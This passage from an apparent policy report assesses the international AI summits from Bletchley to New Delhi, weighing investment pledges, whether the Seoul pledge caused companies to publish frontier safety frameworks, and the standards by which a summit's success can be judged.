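### Who has checked the sums

Public auditors can cover only part of the money. France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), reviewed the state's AI strategy, whose third phase Macron announced at the summit. In a heading, the full report on Vie publique describes the summit as a success in confirming France's international role. That judgement is about diplomacy and does not show that €109 billion arrived. The auditor can follow Bpifrance's contribution, but Brookfield's money is outside its normal work. Similarly, the European Court of Auditors can examine what the Commission spends on gigafactories, but it has no general power to inspect the accounts of the companies behind the private €150 billion.

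Journalists have done more to check individual projects, and the news of Fluidstack's withdrawal came from Bloomberg. In December 2026 the association Data for Good, the reporters' collective Investigate Europe and the research group Hubblo published a map of European data centres. *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance* (Loupia, 2026) reports their estimate that a planned 400-megawatt site in south-west France would use as much electricity as 730,000 households.

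Such comparisons need care. AFP equated the 850-megawatt Fouju campus with 200,000 homes, far fewer than the number given for the other site, although Fouju would use about twice as much power. AFP's comparison may use a home's peak demand, while Data for Good's uses consumption over a year. Megawatts are a safer way to compare projects, and grid contracts make them easier to verify than euros.

They also allow a rough check on the national total. France had about 714 megawatts of data centres at the end of 2024 and is aiming for 2,300 by 2030, according to the Veblen Institute, a French think tank. At the Fouju price of about €36 million per megawatt, the additional 1,586 megawatts would cost about €57 billion, or about half of the €109 billion. Prices vary, and some of the investment is for other things or for after 2030, but the 2030 target gives little reason to expect the whole sum this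 decade.

The promoters' progress reports help in finding projects but are much less useful for judging them, because a general statement that projects are advancing can be true even while one of the largest is collapsing. In January 2026 the Ministère de l'Économie (2026) quoted the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, as saying that the Paris commitments were producing concrete progress and that data-centre projects were gradually taking shape. This was fair for Fouju, which signed its grid contract that month, but the news about Fluidstack came two months later.

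A report is more credible when it names a site, a date and another party that would object if it were false. RTE's contract meets that test. Nvidia's statement that Mistral's chips are running is also specific, although Nvidia sells the chips and part-owns the Fouju campus. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that companies announced more French data centres in November 2026, but new promises don't show whether earlier ones were kept. The government would have been more credible if it had published the status of the 2025 projects on the same day.

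### The $200 billion announced in New Delhi

The headline investment figure for the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was even larger, at more than $200 billion. It should count only as announced money until each investor's share, timetable and projects are clear. Whether attracting investment makes a summit successful is a separate question.

Ten months after the Paris summit, the Fouju project's backers had formed a joint venture and held a public consultation, but had no grid contract or permits. A genuine project announced in New Delhi could easily be at the same stage in December 2026, ten months after that summit, so the lack of a finished data centre would not mean that an investor had broken its word.

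Some details can already be checked. An investor can show when its board approved a project, which would show whether the plan predated the summit. It can also name the site and say whether it controls the land. A utility can confirm a request for power, and a bank can confirm a loan. Multi-year totals need care, because a company that promises $70 billion over seven years and spends evenly would have spent less than $9 billion in the first ten months. If the Indian government published these details for the largest pledges before the Geneva summit in June 2027, it would be disclosing more than France has about the €109 billion.

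## Whether the summits caused what followed them

The Seoul summit probably led a few companies to publish safety frameworks that they would not otherwise have written by early 2025, and it led several others to publish theirs sooner. But the idea for these frameworks came from a non-profit in 2023, and three companies had them before signing the Seoul commitments. Britain also had a testing team before the Bletchley summit. The international network of institutes is the clearest product of the summits.

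### Comparing the record with a world without summits

Attribution means working out how much of an outcome a summit caused:

summit effect = what happened − what would have happened without the summit

Nobody can observe what companies would have done without the summits, so the evidence has to be indirect. If companies published just before a deadline, the deadline probably affected their timing, although a company with a finished document might also hold it back for the publicity. If a company credits the summit in its own framework, that is some evidence of the summit's influence, but companies know that governments like to hear it. Comparing companies' practices before and after a summit shows how much changed, but not why. The best evidence would come from similar companies that did not sign, but there are few of those.

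### Safety frameworks before Seoul

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The same month, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Six did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One of the nine areas in the request was "responsible capability scaling", which meant deciding in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of danger to slow down or pause. The government noted that several companies were already doing this. Ministers had therefore taken an existing idea and put it to companies that had not yet adopted it.

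The companies' answers to the government's policy requests provide a baseline. MIRI, a research institute that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, reviewed them in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). By MIRI's standard, no policy was close to adequate. Only Anthropic had released a full framework, and OpenAI's was on the way. Meta had the worst policy and resisted the government's questions at several points. Microsoft did not mention biological or nuclear risks.

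OpenAI announced its coming policy that month in a post that mentioned both the summit and its July commitments to the White House. It published the framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind must have published its own between Bletchley and Seoul, because METR counts it among the three that existed before the Seoul pledge. So two of the three pre-Seoul frameworks came out after the first summit, and Anthropic's came out in the month of the British request. None of them clearly shows what companies would have done without any summits.

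OpenAI partially paused Astra in August 2026, after the Seoul pledge, but it already had a rule on halting development five months before Seoul. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that OpenAI's December 2023 framework barred it from developing a model further if the model's risk remained above "high" after safeguards. The Seoul pledge could not have been the origin of this rule, though it may have made the rule harder to drop.

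### From three frameworks to twelve

When the companies signed in May 2024, no signatory besides the three with these frameworks had published thresholds or a procedure for dealing with a model that became too dangerous. Meta was testing for some cyber, chemical and biological risks, but there was no public evidence of similar tests at the remaining companies. Even OpenAI, one of the three, released GPT-4o that month without the risk scorecard it had promised to publish.

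By March 2025 nine more companies had a framework, at least in draft, and many had published close to the deadline. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February, four days before the Paris summit opened. Microsoft's first version, xAI's draft and the Cohere document linked in METR (2025) also date from that February, and Meta published shortly before the summit. If the nine had published at an even rate over the ten months after Seoul, only about one framework would have appeared in February.

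The companies' own wording mostly supports a link to Seoul. Microsoft makes a causal claim when it writes that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has "its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. Amazon calls its framework "consistent with" its endorsement of the pledge, and Meta describes the scope of its own as "in line with" the pledge. These phrases are weaker evidence because they would also fit documents the companies had planned anyway.

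The content of Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks is more persuasive evidence of the summits' influence than the way the companies introduced them. Microsoft, which had ignored biological and nuclear weapons in its answer to the British government, made them the first danger in its framework. Meta, which releases many of its models openly, accepted that some might be too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called this a refreshing concession but pointed out that Meta's decision to publish a framework was not entirely voluntary, because it had promised in Seoul to do so.

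### Signatories and non-signatories

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two other companies had. At first sight that looks like a summit effect, but other characteristics predict publication at least as well:

| Company | Home country | White House pledge, 2023 | Seoul pledge | G7 report | EU Code | Framework |
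|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | United States | No | Yes | No | Safety chapter | Yes |
| Mistral | France | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | China | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | China | No | No | No | No | No |

(Google DeepMind appears under the country of its parent company, which signed the White House pledge.)

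Signing in Seoul correctly predicts whether a company published in seven of the nine cases. Signing the White House pledge does so in eight, and home country in all nine. Every American company in the index signed in Seoul, so the index cannot separate the effect of signing from the effect of being American. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai signed, and none of the three published.

The sample is also tiny. Suppose signing made no difference and five of the nine companies published for unrelated reasons. The chance that both non-signatories would be among the four that did not publish is:

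4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6

Five of the seven signatories published, and neither of the two non-signatories did. A pattern this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. Three of the five published before the Seoul summit, so they should not count as evidence that it caused companies to publish. Without them, two of four signatories published and neither non-signatory did, which would happen by chance 40 per cent of the time.

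A larger comparison covers the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues list as signatories of the White House pledge. Ten of them also signed in Seoul, and eight of those ten had published a framework by December 2025. None of the six that did not sign in Seoul (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) is on METR's list. This large gap suggests that the Seoul pledge had an effect, but several of the six mainly use or supply other companies' models, so they had less reason either to sign or to write a framework.

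The underlying problem with all these comparisons is that companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to publish had the least to lose by promising to. Nvidia and Magic joined only three days before the deadline and had frameworks by March. They had probably done much of the work before signing, in which case the framework led them to sign. A fair test would have required governments to choose at random which companies to invite, which no summit host would do.

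### Other pressures on the companies

Several other initiatives pushed companies in the same direction. They began at different times and asked for different things, which helps rule out some of them as causes of the first frameworks.

| Driver | When | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal | 2023 | The basic design, and Anthropic's early start | Why so many companies published in February 2025 |
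| White House commitments | From July 2023 | Testing, and part of OpenAI's motive | Thresholds and halts, which the text does not require; G42 and Naver, which did not sign |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | From 2023, with company reports from February 2025 | General pressure to disclose | Meta and xAI, which published frameworks but no G7 report |
| EU Code of Practice | Legal duties from August 2025 | Later revisions | First versions, which were public by March 2025 |
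| State laws | California's from January 2026 | Later revisions | First versions, for the same reason |

The White House commitments are the most serious alternative explanation for what followed the summits. Eight of the ten Seoul signatories that had also made the White House commitments published a framework, compared with four of the ten that had not. But the White House commitments were mainly about testing, security and disclosure, so a company could keep them without ever saying when it would stop developing or deploying a model. They may have mattered more by getting companies used to making safety promises to governments. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) describes the Bletchley summit as part of a global conversation that already included the White House commitments and the G7 process.

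The laws took effect too late to require the first frameworks, although companies could anticipate some of them. The EU had already adopted its AI Act when most of the nine companies wrote theirs. Legal duties have since become a more direct influence than the summits. Microsoft still traces its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to Seoul, but it now assesses any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It has also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The Future of Life Institute likewise links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

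### The case for a Seoul effect

Unlike METR's proposal and the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge set a date by which each company had to publish a particular document. It also put competitors on one list, so a company without a framework would stand out at the next summit.

On 21 and 22 November 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, the British institute and GovAI also held a working meeting of about 100 people in the San Francisco area. The invitation, reproduced in AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, encouraged signatories to present complete or partial drafts of their frameworks for feedback. The organisers also asked what help companies without a framework would need. The British government said the meeting was meant to help developers put the Seoul commitments into practice (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*). A company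 that wanted to take part fully therefore needed at least a partial draft almost three months before the deadline.

The conference is good evidence of how a summit promise could turn into a document, but it does not show that any company changed its plans. To show that, someone would have to compare the November drafts with the published versions. If a draft had no thresholds, other participants criticised the gap, and the final framework included them, the conference would deserve some of the credit.

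METR's list stopped growing soon after the deadline, which also supports a Seoul effect. No new company joined between March and December 2025. If METR's advocacy, customer demand or the prospect of regulation had been enough to make companies publish, the number should have kept rising. The other possible explanation is that every willing company had already published.

The frameworks from G42 and Naver are the most likely to exist because of the Seoul pledge. Neither company had signed the White House pledge, and both had their headquarters outside the United States and the EU. G42 mentioned its Seoul signature at the top of its announcement. But the Technology Innovation Institute, which is Emirati like G42, published no framework, and Samsung, which is Korean like Naver, produced one only for on-device AI. The Seoul pledge seems to have had little effect except on companies that were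 open to persuasion.

### The case against

Sceptics can cite the companies' statements on the day of the pledge as evidence that Seoul changed nothing. OpenAI (2024) said the commitments aligned "with steps we have already taken" and cited its existing framework as an example of what signatories would publish. That statement is accurate. Amazon said the pledge represented in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). This is less convincing, since Amazon had not published any thresholds at the time and companies have an obvious reason to present a new obligation as existing practice.

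The sceptic's better argument is that the large companies would soon have published frameworks anyway. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belonged to the same industry association for AI safety as the three early publishers, and they could get advice without a summit. In its framework, Amazon thanks METR for feedback. If California's law covered their models, and the companies would otherwise have waited for it to take effect in January 2026, the Seoul summit brought their frameworks forward by about eleven months.

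Even that estimate depends on what the law would have looked like without Seoul. California's legislators built it around the voluntary frameworks that already existed. If only three had existed, legislators might have found it harder to argue that the duty was reasonable. The summit could therefore have affected the law as well as the companies, and treating the summit and the law as separate causes may understate Seoul's effect.

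The dates and Microsoft's explicit statement strongly suggest that the Seoul summit affected publication. The evidence that it led to safer conduct is much weaker. The pledge did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, and OpenAI's rule on halting development is older than the pledge.

The companies' progress reports give little evidence of whether the summits changed what companies did. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI published an update on the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. It included the framework of December 2023 and an industry forum that OpenAI had helped to found in July 2023, before either summit. OpenAI described its activities but did not say which it had started, expanded or kept because of a summit. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, for example six months after a pledge, partly to show whether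 the pledge changed their actions. A company could make such a report more credible by giving the date it began work on its framework, the staff it assigned and any plans it changed.

### Where the institutes came from

The taskforce that became the British institute was already about half a year old when the Bletchley summit opened. Sunak announced the plan for a permanent institute on 26 October, the week before the summit. Britain would probably have had some government testing without the summit, but hosting it gave ministers a strong reason to make the team permanent and present it as a model for other countries.

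The case that the summit led to a new institute is weaker for the United States. Harris announced the American institute days after President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The administration was already building a domestic programme on AI safety and might well have created a similar body without the summit. The summit more plausibly explains the date of the announcement, and perhaps why the two institutes had nearly the same name and began to work together so soon.

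The British government said in September 2024 that countries had "raced to establish" testing bodies since Bletchley. The order of events is right, but Britain had an interest in taking the credit. Governments were also responding to the rapid progress of AI after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. That progress could have led to the taskforce, the executive order, the summit and the later institutes without any one of them causing the others.

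The international network has a much clearer link to a summit. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced its launch in Seoul, and its founding document was a statement leaders signed there, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, immediately before the conference on safety frameworks. But signing the statement did not determine founding membership. Germany and Italy signed but were not among the ten founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

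A similar network might have started in another forum. Five of the ten members belong to the G7, which already had its own AI process, but Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would have had to join some other way. Dennis and colleagues argue that the summits were especially valuable because they included both the United States and China from the beginning. China is not a member of the network, so the most successful institution to come out of the summits did not depend on that advantage.

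## How to judge whether a summit succeeded

People who disagree about whether a summit succeeded often apply different standards. More than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called Bletchley a "missed opportunity" because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already happening, Computer Weekly reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same phrase about Paris for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted more urgency about how fast AI was advancing, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

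### Five standards and who holds them

Hosts tend to judge a summit by its new promises, because they can count them on the last day. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, says that participants "launched concrete actions". Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, used a similar standard after Bletchley. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he credited Britain with "concrete outcomes", including the safety institutes and Bengio's scientific review. But a host can score better on this measure by announcing more, whether or not anything follows.

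Groups that monitor summits prefer to judge them by whether leaders kept their old promises. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) reprints the explanation Achim Steiner gave as head of the UN Development Programme, that the public can return to leaders a year or three years later and ask what they have accomplished. This standard favours summits that promised little, as the G20's perfect score on AI showed.

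Others judge a summit by which countries took part, but they disagree about which ones matter. Dennis and colleagues wrote that without the United States and China the series could become "a largely empty exercise". The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, gives more weight to the countries that earlier meetings sidelined. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praises New Delhi for making their concerns central.

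A more modest standard is that the series continues. In *On the UK Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was "willing to declare this a success" because Bletchley had produced promises of two more meetings. Another summit is useful because it can serve as a deadline, as Paris did for the safety frameworks, though a series can also continue out of habit.

The last standard, whether a summit reduced risk or spread benefits, is the only one that concerns the meetings' purpose. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires evidence of what the summit caused. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged the Paris summit by its contribution to safety and concluded that it had abandoned the work begun at Bletchley.

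### The four summits compared

The table ranks the summits on each standard, using the evidence available by December 2026. Two standards have two rows each because supporters of the same standard want different things.

| Standard | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New promises that outsiders can check | 2nd: scientific report with a deadline | 1st: eight points and a publication date | 4th: many projects, few firm dates | 3rd: usage data due by the next summit |
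| Promises kept so far | 1st: report published, institutes still open, testing uneven | 2nd: twelve frameworks from twenty companies, no shared thresholds | 3rd: new bodies launched, most of the money untraced | Too early |
| Agreement of the United States and China | Joint 1st: both signed | Joint 3rd: China did not sign | Joint 3rd: the United States did not sign | Joint 1st: both signed |
| Number of countries signing | 3rd: 28 | 4th: 27 | 2nd: about 60 | 1st: about 90 |
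| Future of the series | 1st: two more summits promised | 4th: next host already chosen | 3rd: India took over | 2nd: Switzerland confirmed, Emirates announced |
| Risk reduced | 1st, tentatively: government testers found flaws that companies fixed | 2nd, tentatively: more frameworks, weak evidence of safer conduct | No known effect | No known effect |
| Benefits spread | Not a main aim | Not a main aim | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

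Seoul ranks first or last depending on the standard. It produced the most precise promise of any summit, but fewer countries signed its declarations than those of any other summit, and the next host had already been chosen at Bletchley. New Delhi leads on participation, but its main company promise is not due until June 2027. Paris leads on none of these standards, but might lead on the amount of investment announced.

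Averaging the ranks would not settle which summit was best, because someone worried about engineered pandemics and someone worried about access to computing power in Kenya have good reasons to weight the rows differently.

The table also suggests a trade-off between breadth and firmness. The strongest text, the Seoul company pledge, began with sixteen signatories, while about 90 countries endorsed a New Delhi declaration that mostly takes note of voluntary projects. Downs and colleagues would expect this, because each additional government has to accept the wording. But four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and India's choice to emphasise access to AI over severe risks may also explain the weaker declaration.

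Signatures are also an imperfect measure of engagement. The United States sent its vice president to Paris but did not sign. A year later it signed in New Delhi, where Kratsios, a less senior official, spoke for the administration. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that a vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to New Delhi.

### GovAI's three tests for Paris

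Dennis and colleagues published their criteria about three weeks before the Paris summit, so they could not have fitted them to the result. They wanted the summit to secure the future of the series, obtain senior American and Chinese engagement, and show progress on past commitments. GovAI had helped to run the November 2024 conference on safety frameworks, so it was not a neutral judge of progress on past commitments.

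Paris partly secured the future of the series. India held another summit a year later, but the series still has no agreed scope, no open method of choosing hosts and no fixed schedule. Dennis and colleagues thought that six to nine months between summits might suit the speed of AI progress. The gaps have instead grown from almost seven months before Seoul to almost nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. Companies therefore have more time to meet promises due "by the next summit", while models improve faster.

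**American and Chinese engagement.** The Paris summit drew both countries but failed to get them to agree. The United States did not sign the statement, though China did, as Santucci notes in *Paris AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported that the Americans had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The French could hardly have met those conditions in a statement about sustainable AI that also supported two UN projects.

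Progress on past commitments was mixed. The full scientific report was ready, and a second edition has since come out, meeting the aim of continuing it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Seoul Commitment Tracker's finding that six companies had fully met the safety framework pledge, four had partly met it and six had fallen short. Dennis and colleagues had also hoped for more Chinese signatories. Two joined, but neither had published a framework by December 2025.

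At the Paris summit, companies did not have to account for themselves in front of governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the scientific report was discussed in a back room. This matters because the prospect of explaining a missing framework to ministers was one of the few pressures on companies to keep the Seoul pledge.

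Dennis and colleagues added that securing the existing commitments might be more important than strengthening them. By that reasoning, a summit could succeed without producing any new commitments, though few hosts would find that attractive.

Observers disagreed about whether the Paris summit succeeded. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called it a success that brought "much-needed clarity" because it moved the debate away from Bletchley's focus on risk. Transformer found the same shift embarrassing. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, with no guarantee that any of them would win.

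### Using a public consultation as a checklist

Another way to judge a summit is to compare its outcomes with the recommendations made beforehand. Before the Paris summit, The Future Society, a non-profit, consulted more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, according to *Citizens and Experts Unite*. Citizens took part in a separate strand of the consultation.

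A checklist of this kind represents more people than three criteria from one research group, but any percentage calculated from it depends on how the scorer treats partial success. Suppose a summit fully meets three of ten recommendations, partly meets four and ignores three. It scores 30 per cent if only full success counts, 50 per cent if partial success earns half marks and 70 per cent if any progress counts. A simple percentage also gives a recommendation to hold a workshop the same weight as one to set limits on dangerous models. Readers would need to see the score for each recommendation, just as SaferAI published a score for each of its criteria on safety frameworks.

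### What the Oxford memo recommended

In January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed a more permanent structure for the meetings. The 30 authors included researchers from Britain, China and the United States and two employees of Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits contributed at a workshop. Most of the advice has had little effect so far:

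| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the core focus on advanced AI | Paris and New Delhi covered much wider subjects |
| Run two tracks, one for leading AI countries and companies and one for a broader group | Not adopted |
| Meet every year, with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva; no regular meetings in between |
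| Keep a small core secretariat from one summit to the next | Not adopted; each secretariat is improvised |
| Let countries bid to host, and choose two years ahead | Hosts announced up to 2028, but no known bidding |
| Have the past, present and next hosts plan the agenda together over several years | Not adopted; the host sets the agenda |
| Work regularly with the UN and the network of institutes | Some contact with the UN |

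The clearest advance is that hosts are now named early, though the memo may have had nothing to do with it. Even that was uncertain for a while. In spring 2026, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues wrote in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that nobody had confirmed the Emirates' announcement that they would host in 2028.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the series had grown in size and participation but still relied on informal arrangements, which limited its long-term influence on policy. It repeated the call for a lasting secretariat and two tracks, and recommended technical meetings so that a larger public event would not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

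The main argument for a secretariat is that it would preserve knowledge from one summit to the next. Every new host has to organise a complicated event quickly, and according to the 2025 memo, the first hosts had expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack. A few permanent staff could tell a new host what companies had promised and which promises were overdue. They could also prepare interim meetings, where officials would review progress without having to produce an announcement for their leaders.

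Two tracks are harder to defend, because the memo would reserve decisions on advanced AI for countries with significant capabilities or leading companies, and the South Centre complains that developing countries have too little influence. Velasco and colleagues accept the exclusion for the sake of focused work. Their best argument is that a wider group already has the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue brought all 193 member states together in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, a month before Geneva.

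Ó hÉigeartaigh would go further and take severe risks out of the summits. He argued that combining these risks with economic growth, inclusion and present harms would produce weak results on every subject, and that Washington would accept a narrower process more easily. The treatment of the scientific report in Paris supports his argument. However, a separate technical process might not attract heads of government, whose attendance helps make deadlines matter to chief executives. Holding two tracks at one event would keep that advantage, provided the host could not move the severe-risk track to a separate venue.

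### New Delhi's success and its missing tracker

India presented the size of its summit as a sign of success. More than half a million people attended in person, and 92 countries had signed the declaration by March 2026, according to the South Centre. In the title of its press release, the Indian government called the declaration a landmark and highlighted major investment commitments. The attendance shows great public interest in AI but is little evidence of who influenced the outcome. Hickok and colleagues reported that organisers barred civil society groups on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

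Their more important criticism is that the declaration created no way to track voluntary commitments. They described an "accountability deficit" across the whole series of summits and warned that promises could become performative. According to the South Centre, however, the companies in the New Delhi pledge are supposed to report through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process, which slightly weakens this criticism.

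That channel is a weak substitute for a tracker because it does not cover governments, and at least one company, Meta, had not used it by mid-2026. Tanner and colleagues noted that G7 leaders did not mention the process in their own summit texts in June. A company could therefore miss the Geneva deadline without anyone being responsible for pointing it out.

### How Geneva could build in tracking

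Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop that Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications co-hosted in May 2026, with more than 65 participants. Swiss officials said they wanted continuity between summits without duplicating the UN's work. Participants proposed a public register of commitments with named owners and dates, reviews halfway between summits, and some independent monitoring.

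They drew on several existing models. One was the traffic-light tracking used for the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which countries examine each other's human rights records. Another was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for oil, gas and mining. Participants from North America preferred structured annual reviews in the long run but thought a simple tracker more achievable.

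The named owner may be the most useful part of a register. The Bletchley scientific report had a chair, a secretariat and a deadline, and it was published. The Seoul ministers' proposals on risk thresholds had a target date but no one assigned to write them, and no joint proposal followed. These two cases don't prove that ownership made the difference, because agreeing on thresholds is politically harder than summarising research. But a register would at least show, before the summit closed, which promises had no owner.

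A basic register of promises would cost little. Someone would have to record the exact wording of each promise, who made it, when it is due and what evidence would show that they had kept it. Independent monitoring would cost more and cause more arguments, since a host may not want to publish a poor rating for a government it has invited. A university or a group of past hosts could decide whether to publish the ratings instead of the current host.

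Money will limit what Switzerland can do. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) put the planned cost at almost six million francs, roughly a fifth of what Bletchley cost Britain. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti was nevertheless convinced in September 2026 that the summit would succeed. His confidence would mean more if the Swiss government said beforehand what would count as failure.

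### Trust that no scorecard sees

Defenders of the summits can argue that none of these standards measures the main benefit. Officials who have met may call each other sooner in a crisis, and a rival government may seem less threatening after two days of talks. In 2025, Velasco and colleagues made a related claim about companies, writing that the summits had "empowered internal safety teams".

A summit could succeed by building trust even if its declaration was empty. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who harshly criticized the Paris summit, still commended both France and Britain for bringing Americans and Chinese together. But a summit's defenders can use trust to excuse any result. If nothing happens afterward, they can say that the benefits will come later.

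The claim about companies is the easier one to test. A safety team that gained influence should have records of it, such as an approved request for staff or computing power that cites the Seoul deadline. Researchers could ask several companies for such records, with dates, under a confidentiality agreement. They would also need to ask which requests managers refused, since a company would offer its best example.

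Researchers could survey government officials attending a summit, once beforehand and again a year later, asking whom they would contact about a dangerous model and whether they had done so. They could compare the answers with those of officials of similar rank who did not attend. This comparison would be imperfect because governments tend to send people who already have good contacts abroad.

A harder test is how quickly governments warn each other about real AI incidents. Governments could record when they learned of a serious incident and when they told each partner, then let an independent body publish only the delays. If summits build useful trust, officials who met at one should warn each other faster than officials who did not, after accounting for existing alliances.

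The White House's interruption of British testing in September 2026 shows why the prediction has to be made beforehand. A sceptic would say that trust between two close partners failed when it was needed, while a defender would say that trust helped to restore access after 17 days. The episode supports either view because nobody had written down in advance how long a dispute between trusting partners should last.
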